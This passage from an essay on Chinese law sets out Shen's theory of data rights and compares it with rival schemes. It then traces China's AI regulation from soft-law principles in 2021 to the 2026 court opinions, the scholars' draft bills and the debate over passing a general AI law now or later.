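Liu's approach is harder to apply to Lin's car. Liu writes that data from smart devices should belong to the device's owner or user, and that a manufacturer needs that person's permission to collect it remotely. This would give Lin more than Shen does. Yet in the same article Liu also uses smart cars to show how manufacturers shut data sources out, and suggests banning contracts that do this. Parallel holding fits this case better, because the driver decides where to go and the maker decides what to record, which makes it hard to find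 a single decision-maker.

The two scholars are closer on scraping, the automatic copying of data from websites. Liu would let anyone scrape public data if they do not break through technical barriers, and would leave competition law to deal with firms that copy a site's content to offer the same service. Shen would give the scraper rights to hold and use the data internally, but not to compete directly with the site. He mentions training AI models as a typical case for a separate right of use. His rule would bar a developer from republishing a site's restaurant reviews on a rival site. It is less clear how the rule applies if the developer trains a model on the reviews and people ask the model where to eat instead of visiting the original site.

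### Would ownership block sharing?

Shi Jianzhong gives three reasons why ownership suits data poorly. Ownership assumes scarcity, but using data does not use it up. It needs a stable object, but copies of data multiply and are hard to trace. It also gives one owner a complete set of powers, but several firms can process the same data independently. He fears that owners would keep data to themselves.

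Shi would instead layer the rights, separating the people the data is about from those who process it and varying the strength of the processor's rights with the kind of data. A firm could not trade raw data that reveals personal information, trade secrets or matters of national security, and could circulate only a limited amount of it after removing the sensitive details. Derived data could circulate much more freely. Lin's location log would therefore be tightly restricted, while the battery predictions would face few restrictions.

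Parallel holding answers much of Shi's criticism, because the maker cannot deny Lin access to the log. But the source's right then lacks the clearest mark of ownership, and Shen does not explain what he gains by comparing it to ownership. He also offers nothing like Shi's grading. He accepts that personal information or trade secrets may limit or rule out the right to market data, but a firm would want to know in advance which data it can sell.

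In *论数据治理的使用权范式*, Fu Xinhua (2024) proposes making rights of use the foundation of data law. Fu warns that ownership could lead to an "anti-commons", in which so many people can veto the use of a resource that it goes to waste. In *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构*, Ding Xiaodong (2023) doubts that assigning rights would settle disputes, because data gains its value when combined and mixes many people's interests. He would regulate conduct instead, for instance by giving merchants limited access to public data on the platforms where they trade.

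Shen treats the anti-commons as a serious problem and cites it as a reason for the duties he proposes. His rules remove most vetoes by letting co-holders use data internally or grant ordinary licences without each other's consent. Exclusive deals still need consent, so co-holders could veto one the carmaker wanted to make.

Because he relies on duties, his position is also closer to Ding's than their labels suggest. Under both views, a judge would ask whether the platform gave a merchant fair access to the data. A property right would also let its holder sue a stranger who is neither a competitor nor a party to a contract, and the holder could sell or pledge the right. Whether these benefits justify a new kind of property depends partly on how often firms need them, and Shen offers no evidence on that.

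The legislature has not chosen among these schemes. Zhang Anyi's *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* (2026) finds scholars and courts still divided over firms' rights in data, and no breakthrough in legislation. According to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property*, three government bodies run separate registration systems for data as intellectual property, for data property rights and for data as a financial asset. In unfair competition cases, courts treat a certificate from the intellectual property system as preliminary evidence, so a carmaker that had registered its logs there would still have to persuade a judge that it had an interest worth protecting.

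## Regulating AI and the debate on a Chinese AI law

Shen also wrote with Liu Yun, his co-author on computational law, about what AI systems may do to people, a question that rights in data don't settle. Their chapter, *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, cites no rules later than August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It is now mostly of historical interest, though it includes a forecast about a Chinese AI law.

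### Soft law and hard law

Shen and Liu divide AI norms into soft law and hard law, according to whether compliance is mandatory. Soft law consists of government opinions, technical standards, and pledges by industry groups and research institutes. A firm may follow these because it agreed to in a contract, or because customers and journalists would object if it didn't. Hard law comes from the national legislature, binds everyone within its scope, and provides remedies for victims and penalties for offenders. A technical standard can become binding if a statute refers to it.

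Some Chinese online sellers have charged loyal customers more than new ones. In June 2019 a government-appointed committee published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness and the elimination of prejudice, but customers cannot sue over a breach of these principles. They can sue under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which forbids unreasonable price differences based on automated decisions. Shen and Liu say Article 18 of the 2018 E-Commerce Law also bans the practice, but the article as they quote it mainly requires sellers to show shoppers some search results not based on their personal traits, and does not mention prices.

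A practical reason they give for starting with soft law is that statutes take a long time to write and revise. A legislature that acts early may pass a law that is soon obsolete, but if it waits, nobody has clear answers to the problems the technology creates. Principles and standards are easier to change and can provide guidance in the meantime.

They expect a general AI statute to follow, mostly for political reasons. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set 2025 as the date for the first AI laws and regulations and 2030 for a more complete system. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that China should establish sound laws for AI, and delegates to the National People's Congress proposed several AI bills between 2018 and 2021. But most of the bills ended up as research topics, and the legislature's standing committee promised only research in its 2020 work plan. These events are good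 evidence of what the leadership wanted, but they do not show that a general statute would work better than the rules China already had.

One of the two co-authors took part in that research. Shen and Liu write in the chapter that "the author" made suggestions on AI legislation at a December 2020 meeting of the national political advisory body (CPPCC), took on a science ministry project on AI legislation in 2021, and helped the legislature's staff study rules on facial recognition. They do not specify which of them this was.

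### The rules of 2021

Shen and Liu group the existing rules into those on data, algorithms, platforms and particular uses. Under the data rules, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse one made solely by a machine. The rules on algorithms, still in draft at the time, would have required the riskier recommendation services to register within ten working days of starting. Competition guidelines for platforms treated it as an abuse for a dominant company to set different prices according to customers' ability to pay.

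The most concrete rules covered particular uses. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who objected to facial recognition as the only way into their building. Cars being tested on public roads needed a driver ready to take over. Banks that used algorithms to manage investments had to step in if the programs all began to trade the same way and disturbed the market.

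The chapter's distinction between soft and hard law was less clear in practice. Also in July 2021, regulators issued opinions telling food delivery platforms not to set riders' targets by the "strictest algorithm". Shen and Liu call these opinions binding, although they had classed government opinions as soft law.

Their examples of control also come from narrow systems. A driver can take the wheel and a bank can switch off a trading program, but it is harder to say who should step in when thousands of firms build different products on the same general-purpose model. The chapter lists loss of control among the ethical risks from a 2020 draft guideline, but has no rule for that case.

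### What China has enacted since

Much of what Shen and Liu cited as drafts is now binding. According to Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and the government later added rules on deep synthesis, which covers deepfakes, and on generative AI. Shenzhen's AI regulation, which Shen and Liu cited in its July 2021 draft, passed on 30 August 2022 and took effect that November. Its published text keeps a chapter on governance, although the title mentions only promoting industry. The legislature has also added AI clauses to the Cybersecurity Law.

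Shen and Liu were therefore right that binding rules would multiply. But their definition of hard law centres on the national legislature, and most of the new rules came from ministries, local legislatures and courts.

Their more specific forecast, that China would pass a law similar to the EU's AI Act shortly after the EU passed its own, has failed so far. The EU passed the Act in 2024, as Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) note in *人工智能立法*. China still had no national AI statute on 4 November 2026, according to Qin Jianxing (2026) in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*.

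The courts have filled part of the gap. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of opinions on AI disputes, which Li Jingbing (2026), in Caixin's *AI治理*, says are based on liability for fault. Suppose a shop uses AI to make a video in which a well-known doctor seems to recommend its vitamins. The doctor could already sue in 2021, because the Civil Code forbids forging a person's likeness and gives voices similar protection. According to Fang, the doctor can now ask a court, even before suing, to have the platform take the video down. The shop cannot defend itself by arguing that AI generated the content. If the tool's developer was also at fault, the court divides liability according to each party's fault and control over the technology.

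The example supports another of Shen and Liu's claims, that a code's broad provisions can often cover new technology. The doctor's right comes from the Civil Code, and the Court mainly made it easier to enforce.

The opinions also cover liability for AI products and self-driving car accidents, as Lin Nante (2026) writes in Legal Daily's *明晰裁判规则让AI健康发展*. If a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver and the maker may share the loss according to the driver's fault and the product's defects. Shen and Liu set out rules for testing such cars but relied on general law for accidents, including manufacturers' strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products.

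Fang criticises the opinions for leaving several questions open, including whether copyright protects AI output and whether training a model on other people's works infringes their rights. The opinions also have less formal authority than the 2021 facial recognition rules, which were a judicial interpretation. Judges will probably follow the opinions, but must base their judgments on the underlying statutes.

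### Shen in Paris

Shen spoke about AI legislation in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit. The host was a network of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua, that acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the network's creation pivotal for the governance of advanced AI in China. More than 150 people registered, according to Zhan Zhao (2025), in Guangming Online's *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行*, and the other speakers included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

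Shen told the audience that Chinese AI legislation already had several layers. He said it should balance innovation with regulation, give firms legal clarity and fit existing law. He wanted it to define AI, set out basic principles and provide for self-regulation, risk management, transparency and remedies for harm. These mechanisms should match graded levels of risk.

In the chapter, he and Liu wanted a comprehensive law to record the types of AI risk and create ways to identify and resolve them. The Paris outline adds transparency and compensation for victims. Zhan's report does not include a list of high-risk systems, a choice of regulator or a rule on who pays when a system causes harm.

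An audience member asked how countries with different views and levels of development could coordinate. Shen replied that China's drafters had considered the balance between safety and development throughout. He argued that attention to safety should create good conditions for innovation and should not be an excuse to sacrifice development. This is close to the official Chinese position, and it leaves open what a regulator should do when a safety rule slows a product down.

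Tegmark was more definite and wanted governments to review powerful AI systems against safety standards before deployment, as they do with medicines and nuclear plants. Shen's graded system could include such a review at the highest level of risk, but he did not propose one.

Shen and Liu place the duties on the people and firms that develop, control or operate an AI system. Shen does not discuss, in either the chapter or Zhan's report, whether the system itself could hold rights or owe compensation.

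### Advisory posts

Shen also holds or has held several advisory posts on AI. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance lists him as its chief expert on AI laws and regulations, without a start date. According to OxCAIGG, the Oxford project on AI governance, he was a commissioner of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. OxCAIGG also lists him among its own experts. Its profile calls him dean, so his connections with the alliance and OxCAIGG both began by 2022. The International Panel on the Information Environment includes him among its scientists, without giving a role or date.

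These posts show that institutions in China and abroad treat him as an expert on AI law, but none involves a formal role in drafting Chinese law.

### The academic drafts

In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, and two groups of academics soon published complete bills. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the first that August. Its main tool was a "negative list" of AI systems that nobody could develop or release without a government permit. Developers of foundation models, the large models that others build on, would also need a yearly report from a body made up mostly of outside members.

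DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) collects early reactions to the draft. Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI pointed out that the draft's effect would depend on what went on the list, which it left vague. Graham Webster warned against assuming that such drafts become law. Scholars at the same academy had written a personal information bill in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the project then stalled for years, and little of their text survives in the 2021 statute.

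According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), the second group published its scholars' draft on 16 March 2024. The draft pays special attention to "critical AI" and sets penalties for breaking its rules. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* lists Zhang and Yang first among the drafters, who would let developers train models on copyrighted works in most cases. That would answer one of the questions the Supreme People's Court left open in 2026.

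Shen has no known role in either draft. Zhou Hui led the first, and Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun are listed first among the drafters of the second. All three also contributed to *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (2024), a discussion among eight specialists that did not include Shen. His profiles list no work on drafting an AI bill, but they are too short or too old to rule it out. Zhejiang University produced another draft in October 2026.

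By 2024 most Chinese scholars in the field wanted faster legislation, according to the journal editors who introduced the discussion. The scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

### The official plans

The government moved closer to a bill in 2026. On 11 May the State Council published a work plan in which it promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's standing committee published its own plan the same day. The committee asked the responsible bodies to research and draft legislation on the healthy development of AI but set no date for any review, as Chen Lei (2026) reports in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. Its 2020 plan, which Shen and Liu quoted, had called for research but not drafting.

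The state planning agency has since repeated the promise twice. In July its spokesman Jiang Yi said that China would speed up work on an AI law, partly in response to AI's effects on jobs and incomes, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official in the agency's high-technology department, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, alongside more rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

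Cities and provinces are also legislating on AI. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents their rules as a way to explore options for national regulation. Shen and Liu had hoped Shenzhen would play a similar role.

### A general law now or later

Some scholars want the general law soon. Shi Jianzhong, whose scheme of layered data rights competes with Shen's, called in December 2025 for legislation to promote the healthy development of AI, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, called in September 2026 for a Basic Law on AI. According to Chen Bin's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026), Li argues that AI systems used to process information but now also act, and that AI agents are starting to take part in markets. Li therefore wants rules on how to identify an agent, what its user has authorised, what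 records it keeps and how people can control it.

If a factory's AI agent orders 10,000 pumps when the factory needed 1,000, and the supplier's agent accepts at once, a court can apply the Civil Code's rules on contracts and mistakes. But the court still has to find out what the factory had authorised its agent to do, which is much easier if the law already requires the agent to keep a record. Farms, hospitals and shops may face the same problem, so it makes sense to have one rule for all of them.

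In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) argues that China's scattered AI rules leave some risks uncovered and regulate others twice. Wang proposes a dedicated law with public trust in AI as its purpose.

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same law institute as Wang, prefers to start with rules for particular fields and pass a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi told Chen Lei that narrow rules have already dealt effectively with practical problems, and that industries use AI so differently that a law covering them all might contain only empty principles. Meanwhile, drafters will learn what works from court cases and local experiments. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) similarly recommends "moving fast in small steps".

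Zhi's warning about empty principles is serious, since the eight principles of 2019 did not help the hotel customers. But it is more an argument against a vague law than against an early one, and Li's rules on agents could be quite precise. Dai Xin of Peking University, whom Chen Lei also interviewed, suggests that a general law could also be useful if it settled which bodies decide which questions and by what procedure, while leaving room for the details to change.

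The test of ripeness is a weaker part of Zhi's case. Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the current rules perform, but AI changes so fast that they could always find a reason to wait another year. Still, Zhi does not want to leave everything to ministries in the meantime, and would eventually move the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking law. Zhi also considers the lack of rules on data, including the lawful use of training data, the industry's greatest legal obstacle. Shen's data rights scheme is one attempt to supply such rules.

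Shen's position lies between the two camps. The definition and basic principles he called for in Paris belong most naturally in a general law, so he is close to Li and Shi on what China should eventually adopt. He has been closer to Zhi on how to reach that goal. In the chapter, he and Liu defended special rules for particular uses as a way to balance development and security until a comprehensive law exists, and they welcomed local experiments. They also contrasted designing a law in advance with waiting to see how the technology affects people, but did not choose between them. In 2021 he expected a Chinese law soon after the European one. After the EU had passed its law, he set out in Paris what Chinese legislation should contain but, in Zhan's account, gave no date for it.
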